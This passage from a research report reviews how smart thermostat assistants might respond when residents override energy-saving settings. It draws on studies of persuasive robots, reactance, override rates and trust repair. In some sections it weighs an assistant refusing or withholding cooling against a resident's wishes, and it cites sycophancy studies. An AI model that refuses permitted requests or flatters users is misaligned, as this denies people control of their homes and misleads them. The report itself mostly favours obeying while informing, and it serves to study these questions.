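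Information won't show how much people value the cool air. To measure this, the researchers could offer a payment on randomly chosen days, perhaps a dollar for each expensive hour without an override. A resident who still overrides values the cooling at more than a dollar an hour, many times what it costs. Household income would affect the answer, so the researchers should compare each household's overrides on days with and without a payment.

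To test separately for regret, the assistant could show the resident a few afternoons at the end of each week, with the indoor temperature and the cost, and ask which settings they would choose again. It should include afternoons when the resident put up with the heat, because people can also regret being too thrifty, and a survey covering only overrides would miss that. The assistant could then offer to argue, or to impose a short wait, the next time the resident overrides it at peak prices, with no answer preselected. This borrows Sugden's idea of counting how many people take up a tool that constrains them.

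Finally, the assistant should ask who made the change and let them give a reason with one tap. Brandon and colleagues could not tell which household member had overridden the thermostat. Without that information, a researcher could mistake a disagreement between two people for one person's inconsistency.

| What the researchers find | Likely explanation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
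| Many people reverse the change when they hear the price | They didn't know it | Mention the price |
| They reverse it only for a payment | They want the cooling more than the few cents it costs | Obey |
| They keep it, regret it later and ask for help | They have a problem with self-control and recognise it | Use the restraint they chose |
| They keep it and would do so again | The schedule was wrong | Change the schedule |
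| Two people keep reversing each other | They disagree | Help them agree on a rule |

The trial would not need to be very large. To distinguish a reversal rate of 5% from one of 10%, researchers would need about 430 overrides for each of the two spoken responses, or about 1,300 in all if the three responses are equally likely. At the Ontario rate, 600 homes would produce that many in about two months of weekdays. Repeated overrides by the same person add less information than overrides by different people, so careful researchers would recruit more homes or run the trial for a whole summer.

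The answer would help designers decide how strongly an assistant should push back. In the invented example of the resident with a fever, mentioning the price was worthwhile once about 3% of orders were mistakes, while disobeying did better than simply obeying only when more than 40% were. If the experiment found that 5% of overrides were mistakes about the price, an assistant would have reason to mention the price but no reason, for the user's own sake, to refuse. The first part of the experiment would also show whether people act on what they hear.

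## Does arguing change behaviour or provoke resistance?

If a resident asks for 68°F and the assistant objects that cooling is expensive until seven, the resident may settle for 74°F, ignore the objection, or resent it and ask for 66°F. In experiments, comments from a machine changed people's settings most clearly when those people were already trying to save energy. Orders from a machine made people angrier than suggestions did. Nobody seems to have tested the most relevant case, a spoken objection to someone who is hot and has just asked for cooling.

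### The robot cat

*The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) reviews four experiments from Eindhoven University of Technology. Participants programmed a simulated washing machine, choosing settings such as water temperature and spin speed. The iCat, a Philips robot shaped like a cat's head, sat beside them. It can speak and move its lips, eyes and eyebrows. It commented on how much energy their choices would use, with words such as "fantastic", "good", "bad" and "awful".

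- **Cat or meter.** In the first experiment, 33 people each programmed ten washes. Those who heard the cat saved more energy than those who saw a meter showing kilowatt-hours. The biggest changes followed the cat's criticism.
- **Praise or criticism alone.** The second experiment gave each person only one kind of comment. It also added a non-social version, in which the screen turned red and a buzzer sounded for wasteful settings, or the screen turned green and a pleasant ring sounded for thrifty ones. The cat still did better, and criticism did better than praise. Praise even seemed to encourage some people to use more.
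- **Similar or mixed washes.** In the third, 120 people did the same 16 washes in different orders. Criticism had a larger effect when similar washes followed one another, probably because people could apply the comment straight away.
- **One goal or two.** In the fourth, the researchers told some of 73 students only to save energy and told the rest to get the clothes clean as well. The energy score fell by 0.16 on average after criticism and by 0.05 after praise. Adding the second goal weakened the effect of praise but not of criticism.

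In the fourth experiment, the energy score fell about three times as much after criticism, but the score isn't in kilowatt-hours, so we can't tell how much electricity a household would save. Midden and Ham do report that in earlier work, an energy meter on a washing machine's control panel cut energy use by 18%, both in the laboratory and in the field.

### Whether criticism deserves the credit

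Regression to the mean could explain part of the apparent advantage of criticism over praise. The cat criticised people just after they had chosen a wasteful setting and praised them just after they had chosen a thrifty one. Somebody who has just picked an unusually hot wash will probably pick a cooler one next, even without criticism.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the falls after criticism. Chance alone should produce the largest falls when a very hot wash comes before an unrelated cool one, yet criticism worked better when the washes were similar. Comparing the cat with the meter avoids this problem because it compares whole groups of people, but the 33 participants were split into three groups of about 11.

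A bigger difficulty for household assistants is that the researchers asked participants to save as much energy as possible. To them, "awful" meant they were doing badly at a task they had accepted. They also didn't pay for the electricity or have to wear the clothes. The resident at 4 pm has accepted no such task and will feel the result of any compromise within minutes. Midden and Ham write that earlier feedback studies failed to lower consumption when they didn't engage people in setting a goal.

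Plain information can also change behaviour without scolding. *Get rid of the eco-button!* (Visser and Schoormans, 2023) reports an experiment in which 779 European washing machine users set a simulated control panel for three baskets of laundry. One feature showed how much more or less energy each choice would use. Another ran every programme in an energy-saving mode that users could not switch off. People whose panels had either feature used 15% less energy than people with an optional eco-button, who pressed it for only 15% of washes.

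Showing people the consequences of a choice worked about as well as making the choice for them, probably because few participants understood how temperature and programme length affect energy use. A one-sentence explanation could likewise help a resident who sets the thermostat to 60°F thinking this will cool the house faster, but not one who knows the price and wants the cool air.

### How researchers measure reactance

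Reactance is partly a feeling and partly something people do. Most researchers measure the feeling with a questionnaire, usually with three parts:

- **Threat to freedom.** People say how far they agree with statements such as "The message tried to pressure me," an item in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*.
- **Anger.** They rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message makes them.
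- **Negative thoughts.** They say whether their thoughts about the message or the machine were good or bad.

Some people bristle at almost any advice, so careful researchers also measure this tendency and allow for it in the analysis.

Behaviour is harder to interpret. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* warns that people who don't follow a robot's request may have missed or misunderstood it. The resident who hears the price and keeps 68°F has ignored the advice, but may feel no resentment. A clearer sign of resistance would be a move in the opposite direction, such as asking for 66°F after the assistant has recommended 74°F. Even then, researchers would need a comparison group that heard no objection, since some people lower the setting a second time only because they are still hot.

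### Orders, faces and conflicting goals

The Eindhoven laboratory that found the cat persuasive also found that robots could provoke people. In *The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010), people programmed a washing machine while a robot advised them in mild or threatening language. A typical threatening line began "You have to set the temperature". Threatening advice aroused more reactance than mild advice, and people were more likely to respond by doing the opposite. They reported the most anger when the robot used threatening language and had a different goal from theirs, for example when one goal was to save energy and the other was to get cleaner clothes.

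When an assistant speaking for the grid says "You have to stay at 78", it is using threatening language to promote a goal the resident may not share, which is the combination that made people angriest.

The messenger's appearance also affects reactance. Midden and Ham cite an online experiment from their own group in which people read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as text alone, with a picture of a robot, or with a short film of the robot. The advice was the same, but people felt more reactance when the robot appeared, and controlling language again increased it. A later laboratory experiment, *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), found that a robot with head movements, facial expressions and an emotional tone of voice aroused more reactance than a plainer one, especially when people felt involved in the task.

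A talking face led people to save more energy than a meter did, but it also aroused more resentment than text. Both results make sense if people respond to a lifelike machine somewhat as they would to a person, taking its opinion more seriously and resenting its orders more. The messages also differed, since the cat judged the user's choice ("awful") and the threatening robot denied that there was a choice ("you have to"). A harsh judgement can be useful to people who are trying to do well, but an order mainly asserts control over them.

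Briggs and Scheutz, whose small robot refused to walk off a table, found in other experiments that some people relented when a robot protested aloud against an order. The robot had just built a tower and objected that it was unfair to be told to knock it down. A thermostat that said a 68°F setting hurt its feelings might also have some effect, but it would be manipulating the resident with a feeling it has given them no reason to believe in.

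### Thermostat notices

The closest evidence on wording comes from Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), in *Don’t touch that dial*. They asked 500 Americans to imagine that their utility had sent them a smart thermostat, and to say which temperatures they kept at home on a cold winter day. Participants then read a notice from the thermostat, which had a name and a cartoon face. The researchers randomly varied three things:

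- The notice used one of four wordings, from "might" to "must".
- The new temperature was either within the person's usual range or 2°F below it.
- Some notices gave the weather outside as a reason for the change, and others gave no reason.

Average scores on the five-point scales rose with the force of the wording.

| Wording of the notice | Anger | Threat to freedom |
|---|---|---|
| "You might want to change your thermostat setting" | 1.37 | 2.21 |
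| "Your thermostat setting has been changed" | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| "Your thermostat setting will be changed" | 1.64 | 2.63 |
| "You must change your thermostat setting" | 2.00 | 3.03 |

Only the message using "must" differed reliably from the other three. People minded it more than a notice that the thermostat had already made the change, which suggests that being given orders can annoy people more than losing control of the setting. The average anger at "must" was still only 2 out of 5.

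The wording made no detectable difference to whether people said they would accept the temperature. When the temperature was too cold for them, giving a reason raised their average stated likelihood of accepting it from 2.82 to 3.46 out of 5. For temperatures within their usual range, the average was about 3.7 with or without a reason. This interaction between reason and temperature is weak by the strict standard that Heatherly and colleagues set, so the result needs repeating.

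The reason given was also weak. The notice said only that it was 50°F outside with 45% humidity and a light wind, which hardly explains why the house should be colder than its occupants like. Almost any reason may make people more willing to accept a change, which would help a utility with a bad case as much as an assistant with a good one.

Wording had no effect on any measure of reactance in an earlier study of 252 people, described in *The role of psychological reactance in smart home energy management systems* (Heatherly, 2021). Everyone in that study read the weather as a reason, and Heatherly suspected that this had calmed them. But in the larger study, "must" also angered people who had read the weather. The earlier study's strongest word was "should", and its thermostat had no face. Either difference could explain why wording had no effect there.

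Heatherly also sent the 500 people a second notice, which proposed 3°F below their usual range. People whose first notice had been acceptable became more annoyed than before. They ended up about as annoyed as those whose first notice had been unwelcome, so an acceptable first notice did not make people more patient with a later one.

All of this was hypothetical, so nobody sat in a cold room or had to get up and change a real thermostat. People may be more tolerant of a notice on a screen than of one that arrives while they are cold.

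### What feedback does in real homes

Experiments in homes have tested milder messages on many more people. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues hung notices on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, showing each household's electricity use and the neighbourhood average. Households that had been using more than average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those that had been using less increased theirs by 0.89.

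That increase probably came from low users taking the average as a guide to what was normal, rather than from reactance, since the notice hadn't ordered anybody to do anything. When the researchers added a hand-drawn smiling face to the low users' notices, the increase almost disappeared. The cat's praise did little to make people save more, but the smiling face helped people who were already thrifty to stay that way. An assistant that tells a careful household it uses less than its neighbours should probably add that this is good.

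The economist Hunt Allcott examined a much larger version of the idea in *Social norms and energy conservation* (2011). Opower, whose software also ran the Californian thermostats, posted reports to randomly chosen customers of utilities across the United States. The reports compared each household's energy use with that of similar homes nearby and gave tips on saving energy. The experiments covered about 600,000 households, including a control group that got no reports. The reports cut electricity use by 2% on average, roughly the same as switching off an old 60-watt bulb for ten hours a day. The heaviest tenth of users cut their use by 6.3% and the lightest tenth by 0.3%.

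So, unlike in San Marcos, the lightest users didn't start using more energy. Opower's reports included smiling faces for efficient households, but Allcott compared households just above and just below the line for a better rating and found that the ratings made little difference. The smiling face may have mattered less than the San Marcos experiment suggested, or only on a notice that contained almost nothing else.

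People also respond differently to the same report. In *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology* (2013), Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn combined results from a Californian utility's experiment with data on residents' politics. The reports were two to four times as effective with liberals as with conservatives, who were also more likely to dislike them and opt out. An earlier version of the paper predicted that a Republican household with no sign of environmental commitment would use 1% *more* energy after getting the reports. Politics correlates with income, house size and much else, so ideology alone may not explain the gap. But the gap fits the Eindhoven laboratory results, in which people resented advice most when it served a goal they didn't share.

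The largest saving came from feedback at the moment of use. For *Overcoming Salience Bias* (2018), Verena Tiefenbeck and colleagues put small meters in the showers of 697 Swiss households. For the first ten showers, the meters showed only the water temperature. Some then began to show the water and energy used so far, along with a polar bear on a melting ice floe. Households with this display used 22% less energy per shower than the others over the two-month study.

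The Swiss households had volunteered, so they may have been keen to save. In a later experiment, Tiefenbeck and colleagues put similar meters in hotel rooms, where the guests hadn't volunteered and didn't pay for the water. The guests' energy use per shower still fell by 11%. Feedback evidently works on people who haven't promised to save energy, though a promise seems to help.

A shower is a favourable case for changing behaviour, because a person who sees how much they are using can turn off the tap a minute sooner and lose very little. Most people also don't realise that heating water uses a lot of energy. A resident who accepts a thermostat setting of 74°F when they wanted 68°F gives up more comfort, and for longer.

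### Language models that disagree

Unlike a shower meter, an assistant built on a language model can argue back. Several recent experiments compare models that agree with people to models that challenge them, but none involves a thermostat.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same model. One put accuracy first and disagreed when it saw a reason to, two flattered people to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In the first study, 200 people discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media. Users of the accuracy-first version rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version, and were the least satisfied of the four groups.

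People changed their opinion about as often in discussions with the accurate version (36%) as with the uninstructed version (38%). They became less confident more often with the accurate version (14% of discussions compared with 4%), although the overall test of that difference was borderline. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with the model's comments. Those who had the accurate version added more words, but their final emails were no better.

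Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two, because its agreeing, neutral and challenging models had identical instructions on tone. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who talked to the agreeing model felt better understood and said they were more likely to act on its advice. When another 500 people tried all three, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one.

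The result on acting on advice is weaker evidence against an assistant that objects than it looks. An agreeing model mostly recommends what people already want to do, so their intention to follow its advice doesn't show that the advice changed their behaviour.

Other experiments found that disagreement did change people's minds, or that agreement hardened them:

- *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% after a balanced one. But only 83 people took part, and the researchers looked for changes in the chat logs, where people may concede a point just to move on.
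- In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a model that either agreed or disagreed with them. According to Naveed and Fain, the agreeing model made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.
- *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that conversations with a model persuaded people substantially more than fixed hints, and more than conversations with other people did.

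That last finding calls for care. The experimenters told some of the models to give wrong answers, and an assistant that can hold a conversation may be just as good at talking a resident with a fever out of the cooling they need. Also, someone discussing a four-day week has time to think, while a resident who has just come in from the heat may not want any discussion, however good the arguments.

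### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single one can show why their results differ. Comparing them suggests a few possible explanations.

| Experiment | People's own goal | What they got | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cat | To save energy, as instructed | A judgement on each choice | While choosing | Larger savings than with a meter |
| Threatening robot | The same as the robot's or different | Orders | While choosing | Anger, and more people doing the opposite |
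| Thermostat notices | Comfort or saving, as they preferred | A suggestion, an announcement or an order | In an imagined situation | More anger at "must", but no less acceptance |
| Opower's reports | Varied | A comparison with neighbours | Weeks after using the energy | 2% less electricity |
| Shower meter | Probably to save, as volunteers | A running total | During the shower | 22% less energy per shower |

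A shared goal seems to matter most. It was present when the cat's harshest comments worked, and conflicting goals produced the most anger in the robot experiment. Whether people shared the goal could also explain much of the political difference that Costa and Kahn found. The hotel guests show that a shared goal isn't essential, at least when saving requires almost no sacrifice.

Timing probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 22%. A household can't learn from a report that arrives in September which afternoon in August was expensive, while a running total covers the shower the person is still taking. But the 2% is a saving on all of a home's electricity and the 22% only on the energy for a shower, so the 22% would be a much smaller share of the household's total.

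Wording affected anger more reliably than it affected behaviour. The word "must" annoyed people without making them less willing to accept the temperature, and only the experiment with the threatening robot found that people did the opposite of what they were told. Participants in that experiment had a control panel and could act on their annoyance at once, while Heatherly's could only tick a box. A resident with a thermostat on the wall is more like the participants with the control panel, because the resident can also act at once.

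Finally, people could ignore almost all of the messages that saved energy. The cat couldn't stop a hot wash, and the shower meter couldn't turn off the water. The evidence from the cat and the shower meter therefore doesn't apply to an assistant that objects and also withholds cooling until the resident answers.

### Two ways to object to 68°F

Suppose the assistant is going to object at 4 pm. It could say this and leave the thermostat at 78°F:

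> You must keep the house at 78 until seven. Setting it to 68 is wasteful when the grid is short of power.

Or it could set the thermostat to 68°F and say this:

> I'm setting it to 68. The grid is short of power, so that will cost about 60 cents an hour extra until seven. I'd suggest 74. Do you want that instead?

Based on the evidence, the order will make more people angry, and an expressive voice will add to their anger. Judgements like "wasteful" worked for the cat, but they will work less well on someone who never set out to save. Some residents will give in, some will repeat themselves, and a few may ask for a colder setting than they first wanted. Nobody can say how many will respond in each way, because Heatherly and colleagues found that wording had no effect on acceptance, while Roubroeks and colleagues found that threatening advice backfired.

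The suggestion should cause less resentment, since it gives a reason and the resident already has the cooling. It should persuade some people who thought the cheap rate still applied. Most of the others will probably keep 68°F, because 60 cents an hour is a small price for relief on a hot day. Neither sentence is likely to cut demand at 4 pm by much.

When a household has set itself a target, the assistant could be blunter than just quoting a price. If the resident asked in May for help keeping the August bill under $150, it could say, "That would put you over the $150 you were aiming for." The goal is the resident's own, as it was for the people who heard the cat. The assistant should still set 68°F if the resident wants it.

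The right wording also depends on the danger. If a heater is leaking carbon monoxide, "You must get out of the house" will annoy some people slightly more than "You might want to leave," but it is much harder to misunderstand. In the notice experiment, "must" caused only mild anger on average, so that anger is worth risking when a life depends on the message, but not when only 60 cents is at stake.

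### An experiment on wording

Researchers could adapt the trial for telling mistaken overrides from real preferences, and use it to find out whether objections work and whether they backfire. The assistant would again obey first, then add one of four remarks:

- "The cooling is now set to 68."
- The same sentence, with the price and a suggestion of 74°F.
- The price and the suggestion, followed by "That's a wasteful setting."
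- The price, followed by "You must go back to 74."

Each household should hear only one kind of remark all summer, because a resident who resents an order on Monday may still be annoyed when a polite suggestion arrives on Tuesday. The researchers should also invite a random half of the households to set a savings target in advance. That would show whether disapproval affects real cooling only when people have a goal, which the Eindhoven experiments couldn't show.

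The main measure would be the temperature the household settles on within 15 minutes. The researchers should separately count how often people choose a colder setting than they first asked for, and compare this with the households that heard only the neutral sentence. They should also ask a few people at random how annoyed they were, and record who turns the remarks off. Some of Opower's customers would have paid to stop getting its reports, though they could throw them away, and remarks spoken aloud in the kitchen are harder to ignore.

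If the settings households choose typically vary by about 3°F, the researchers would need roughly 560 households for each remark, or about 2,250 in all, to detect an average difference of half a degree. Testing whether a savings target changes the effect would take several times as many. A utility with a large thermostat programme could find enough households.

If disapproval led to warmer settings in homes with a target and colder ones in homes without, an assistant should criticise only people who have asked for help. If neither the price nor the suggestion worked better than the neutral sentence, the assistant would have little reason to argue about money and could limit its objections to cases like the leaking heater.

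## What users do over months: overriding, disabling and losing trust

An objection that saves energy in July may do harm by September if the household has stopped listening to the assistant or unplugged it. Most experiments on wording are too short to show this. The longer records come mainly from utilities that adjust thermostats during demand response events. People override a minority of these events, and households that override once tend to do it again. In Sacramento, where customers can always override, few say they intend to leave the program. There seems to be no comparable record for assistants that argue.

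### Four ways to stop cooperating

Suppose the resident of the hot house gets tired of hearing about peak prices. They may override a single event, in which case the utility loses a few hours of reduced demand but can adjust the house again next time. They may change a setting, such as by putting a permanent hold on the thermostat or turning off the assistant's remarks, and the change lasts until somebody reverses it. Or they may leave the programme or unplug the device, which ends their cooperation.

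Residents may also leave the assistant on but stop listening to it, and do what they would have done anyway. Designers will find this the hardest response to detect, because it leaves no distinct mark in the log. It could also be the most dangerous, since residents who ignore the assistant's voice when it quotes prices may also ignore it when it warns about carbon monoxide.

A single override may help keep a household in the programme, because someone who can cool the house on an evening when they have guests has less reason to quit. Making overrides harder may therefore reduce their number but lead more households to leave.

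### The record from demand response events

Published override rates run from about 13% to nearly 40%, although several of the studies draw on the same pool of ecobee customers who share their data with researchers. In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021), Sarran, Gunay and colleagues found a rate of 12.9% across 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. The average event started at about 3 pm and lasted three hours, much like the one on the hot afternoon. In the pilot that *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) describes, participants opted out of 13% of summer events and 6% of winter ones. But *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports that ecobee users overrode 35% of events.

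Override rates may differ between studies because researchers count different things. Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) examined 1,509 summer events on 990 ecobee thermostats in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*. They counted an event as adjusted if someone ended it early or had set a manual hold before it began. By that definition, users adjusted 38.5% of events, mostly by setting a hold beforehand. Customers learned of each event a day ahead, and the researchers think they lowered the temperature in preparation. That would be a workaround, because the house would start the event cooler and return to the cooler setting afterwards.

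Many of those holds may have had nothing to do with the event. Manual holds were common in the Ontario homes that Blonz and colleagues studied, so many would coincide with any event by chance. To count the real workarounds, researchers would have to compare holds before events with holds on equally hot days without events.

Overrides matter more in long events than in short ones. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav (2023), in *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs*, combined recorded overrides with a model of California's power system. Overrides had little effect when events lasted an hour, but could remove 60% of a programme's reliability value (its contribution to preventing blackouts) when events lasted three or four hours. That is far more than the share of events people override, perhaps because they override late in the event or on the hottest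 days, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

### Thirty minutes, or fifteen

*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) measured how soon people override thermostat settings. It used records from 27,764 ecobee thermostats, concentrating on about 1,400 single-occupant homes. People who changed the temperature by 2°F typically did so about 30 minutes after the previous change of setting, while those who changed it by 8°F did so after about 15 minutes.

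The half-hour figure describes how quickly people manually adjusted a thermostat after an earlier change, if they did so within two hours. Kane and Sharma left out anyone who waited longer or never touched the thermostat. The earlier change could be of any kind, and more than half the time the same user had made it. The data contained too few demand response events to analyse. For these reasons, the figure doesn't show that half of a utility's customers would override its changes within half an hour.

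The 8°F is also the size of the person's correction, which may differ from the change the device had made. Someone very uncomfortable acts sooner and turns the dial further. The resident who wants a 10°F correction, from 78°F to 68°F, is therefore unlikely to sit through a long argument first.

A dissertation from the same university, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, proposes that discomfort accumulates, so a slightly warm house can eventually prompt an override that a hot one would prompt sooner. On one statistical measure, models built on this idea and fitted to each household predicted overrides better than models with a fixed comfort limit. On another, they did about equally well. If the theory is right, an assistant should object less readily to an override at 6 pm than at 4 pm, because the resident has put up with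 two more hours of warmth.

### Whether overriding becomes a habit

Past overrides of demand flexibility events were a critical predictor of later ones in *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study of about 5,000 American households. Sarran and colleagues found that people who often change their thermostats on ordinary days also override more events.

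A household may override repeatedly because the same problem recurs, not because one override leads to the next. A badly insulated top-floor flat, for example, gets too hot in every event, so its occupants may have good reason to override each time. They need a smaller adjustment, and a stricter assistant would only make them more miserable.

Both studies also link overrides to a household's past experience of events, but the link is hard to interpret. If experienced households override less, they may have got used to events, or the annoyed ones may have dropped out. If they override more, they may be losing patience, or they may live where summers are hot and the utility calls many events.

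*Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, reports a field test that controlled thermostats in 63 Californian homes over several seasons. In spring 2025 the researchers sent some of the homes a new instruction every hour, so participants could receive up to seven notifications in one control period. No thermostat carried out the whole series of instructions on any test day. The researchers think the repeated notices wore out people's tolerance.

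That may be so, but there are more ordinary explanations. These thermostats rejected an instruction only when they were not in cooling mode, and many households may have had the cooling off in May. A device also has more chances to fail when it receives a series of instructions than when it receives one.

The same researchers found slightly more opt-outs on days when the thermostat cooled the house in advance. Some participants told interviewers they noticed the warmth more after the cool spell. An assistant that offers to precool the house at 2 pm should therefore check afterwards whether the household liked it.

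### Sacramento's four summers

Sacramento's municipal utility has run a thermostat programme since 2022 and has always let customers override events. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, by Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, evaluates the programme; two of the three work for the utility. Customers receive up to $50 for joining, and most then get $25 a summer. The utility calls at most 15 events a year, each lasting up to four hours.

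| Summer | Events | Customers under direct control | Average cut per home in an event hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | 5,010 | not given |
| 2023 | 8 | 15,534 | 0.71 kW |
| 2024 | 15 | 21,711 | 0.77 kW |
| 2025 | 6 | 28,306 | 0.78 kW |

Over the last three summers the average cut was 0.74 kilowatts, about a quarter of what a home would otherwise have drawn. It shows no sign of shrinking as the programme ages. However, the average includes both new and old customers, so it could hold steady even if the people who joined in 2022 were overriding more every year. There were also only six events in 2025, which gave customers little chance to tire of them.

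Customers who answered the utility's survey seem content. Only 6% said they were unlikely to stay, and fewer than 18% were dissatisfied with any of 18 aspects of the programme. But these results cover only people who stayed and replied, so they probably leave out anyone who quit in July because the bedroom was unbearable.

Growing enrolment also hides departures, and the evaluation gives no retention rate. Departures are easier to see among customers on a special tariff, who pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events and 2 cents less at most other times in summer. The utility stopped recruiting for this group after 2023, so newcomers no longer replaced the people who left. Membership fell by 8%, from 657 in 2023 to 606 in 2024, and by a further 5%, to 573, in 2025. Some of those who left will have moved house, but the utility had mostly picked households likely to save money on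 the tariff, which gave them an unusually good reason to stay.

Other utilities' figures can look better than they should because, as Bourg and colleagues note, utilities routinely remove customers who often opt out or who cut little demand. A programme that removes its most frequent overriders in the autumn will report fewer overrides the next summer, even if the remaining customers behave as they did before.

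### Settings that stay changed, and workarounds

Most people rarely revisit a thermostat's settings. Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed records from 1,263 Californian homes between 2017 and 2025 in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*. The largest group, 63% of households, used only the factory schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), and the group's temperatures did not drift from year to year. Another 29.5% gradually added their own schedules, and labels in the data include "movie time" and "flex alert". The study favoured devices with long and complete records, so the sample probably includes few households that removed the thermostat.

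A resident who mutes a talking assistant on a bad day may leave it muted for years, just as most Ontario users never moved the eco+ slider. People should therefore be able to mute its remarks about price and still hear its warnings about gas.

Interviews with owners of learning thermostats suggest why some take back control. Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman spoke to 23 Nest users for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013). *In pursuit of thermal comfort* (Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) recounts that many could not always tell why the thermostat had set a particular temperature or whether their own adjustments had influenced it. Some developed workarounds to get the comfort or savings they wanted. In a 2014 follow-up with Jodi Forlizzi, Yang and Newman found that the Nest changed how people controlled their heating, but only for a while.

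People can also block automation without meaning to. One thermostat brand in the Californian field test has a permanent hold that blocks both the schedule and outside adjustments. Nearly all the thermostats that repeatedly rejected instructions belonged to people who set the temperature by hand. None of the interviewed users of that brand had noticed the event notices on the device or in the app. An assistant that treated these holds as deliberate refusals and began to argue would be misreading people who had not objected.

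### Whether people keep listening

The best evidence on repeated messages concerns Opower's home energy reports. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (2014), Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers followed households at three sites for several years. After each of the first few reports, people cut their electricity use, then began to slip back before the next one arrived. The savings became steadier with more reports. When the utilities stopped sending reports to some households after about two years, those households' savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. Households that kept receiving reports went on to save more.

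So people did not stop paying attention to the reports over two years of repetition. But a report comes in the post only every month or two, and people can choose when to read it. A remark at every peak-hour override would come far more often, and could come while the user is standing in a hot kitchen.

Displays that show electricity use all day have a worse record. *Keeping Energy Visible?* (2013), by Tom Hargreaves and colleagues, reports follow-up interviews with British households that had lived with energy monitors for a year. The monitors had faded into the background of daily life. Their owners knew more about what used power, but that didn't necessarily lead them to use less, and some were frustrated by how little more they could cut. The households had mostly learned what they could from the monitors rather than lost trust in them. If an assistant quotes the same peak price every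 afternoon, its users will probably have nothing more to learn from it within weeks.

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a 17-month experiment with about 1,000 Canadian households that shows how much depends on attention. Each household had its own random schedule of three or four peak events a month and was paid for using less electricity during them. In one programme, the utility automatically cut the use of heaters, water tanks or car chargers, and the household could cancel this in an app. In another, people had the same equipment but had to start the cuts themselves. In the third, they made all the changes by hand.

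| Programme | Average cut during events | When the household did not open the app that day | When it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with an override | 26.3% | 22% | 25% |
| Remote control by app | 4.8% | about 2% | 6% |
| By hand | 5.3% | about 2% | 6% |

The values in the first column don't fall between those in the last two because the last two average household-level estimates. The best savers in the remote-control programme opened the app on 61% of days, which is a lot of effort for a payment of a few dollars. Roughly doubling the reward made no detectable difference.

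Much like the two weaker programmes, an assistant that has to persuade its user every time depends on somebody attending to it again and again for small sums. Changing the setting first and letting the household cancel saves far more, though some of that saving may come from people who never noticed the change.

### False alarms and apologies

Households sometimes disconnect a device that warns too often, and then they miss its real warnings too. *Ionization and Photoelectric Smoke Alarms in Rural Alaskan Homes* (2000), by T. M. Fazzini and colleagues, compared two types of smoke alarm. The ionization type had more than eight times the rate of false alarms. By the follow-up visit, households had disconnected 19% of the ionization alarms and only 4% of the photoelectric ones.

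People who keep an unreliable alarm connected may still stop responding to it. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) had students track a moving target while an automated aid watched a second display for faults. An aid that raised false alarms hurt their performance more than one that missed faults. It made them slower to act on its warnings and less willing to rely on it when it gave no warning. The assistant imagined earlier, which wrongly refused ten orders for every dangerous one it caught, could easily lead a household to ignore its correct refusals too.

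Apologies can help restore trust, depending on when they come. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested this in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), using a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. After a robot made a mistake while guiding people, an immediate apology or promise did not restore their trust. The same words worked when the robot waited to say them until it next asked people to follow it.

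There is a limit to how often an assistant can repair a user's trust. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes, and tested whether apologies, explanations, promises or denials could repair trust. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials were the least effective.

A home assistant that wrongly questioned an order on Monday should therefore mention the mistake the next time it objects. It might say, "I was wrong about the bedroom on Monday, but there's a sensor there now and it reads 64." These were short laboratory tasks, however, in which the machines had made real errors. A resident may be just as annoyed by a correct refusal. Apologising for it would be misleading, and it isn't clear what would work instead.

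### When stronger pushback costs more than it saves

Stronger pushback may cut more demand in each event and still cut less over the years, if it drives people away. Suppose a share *r* of households stays in a programme from one summer to the next, and each home cuts demand by *s* kilowatts during an event. Over *T* summers with the same number of events, the total for each home that joined is proportional to

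*s* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*T*−1)).

If *s* is Sacramento's 0.74 kilowatts and 6% of households leave each year, so that *r* is 0.94, the bracket comes to 4.43 over five summers and the total is 3.28.

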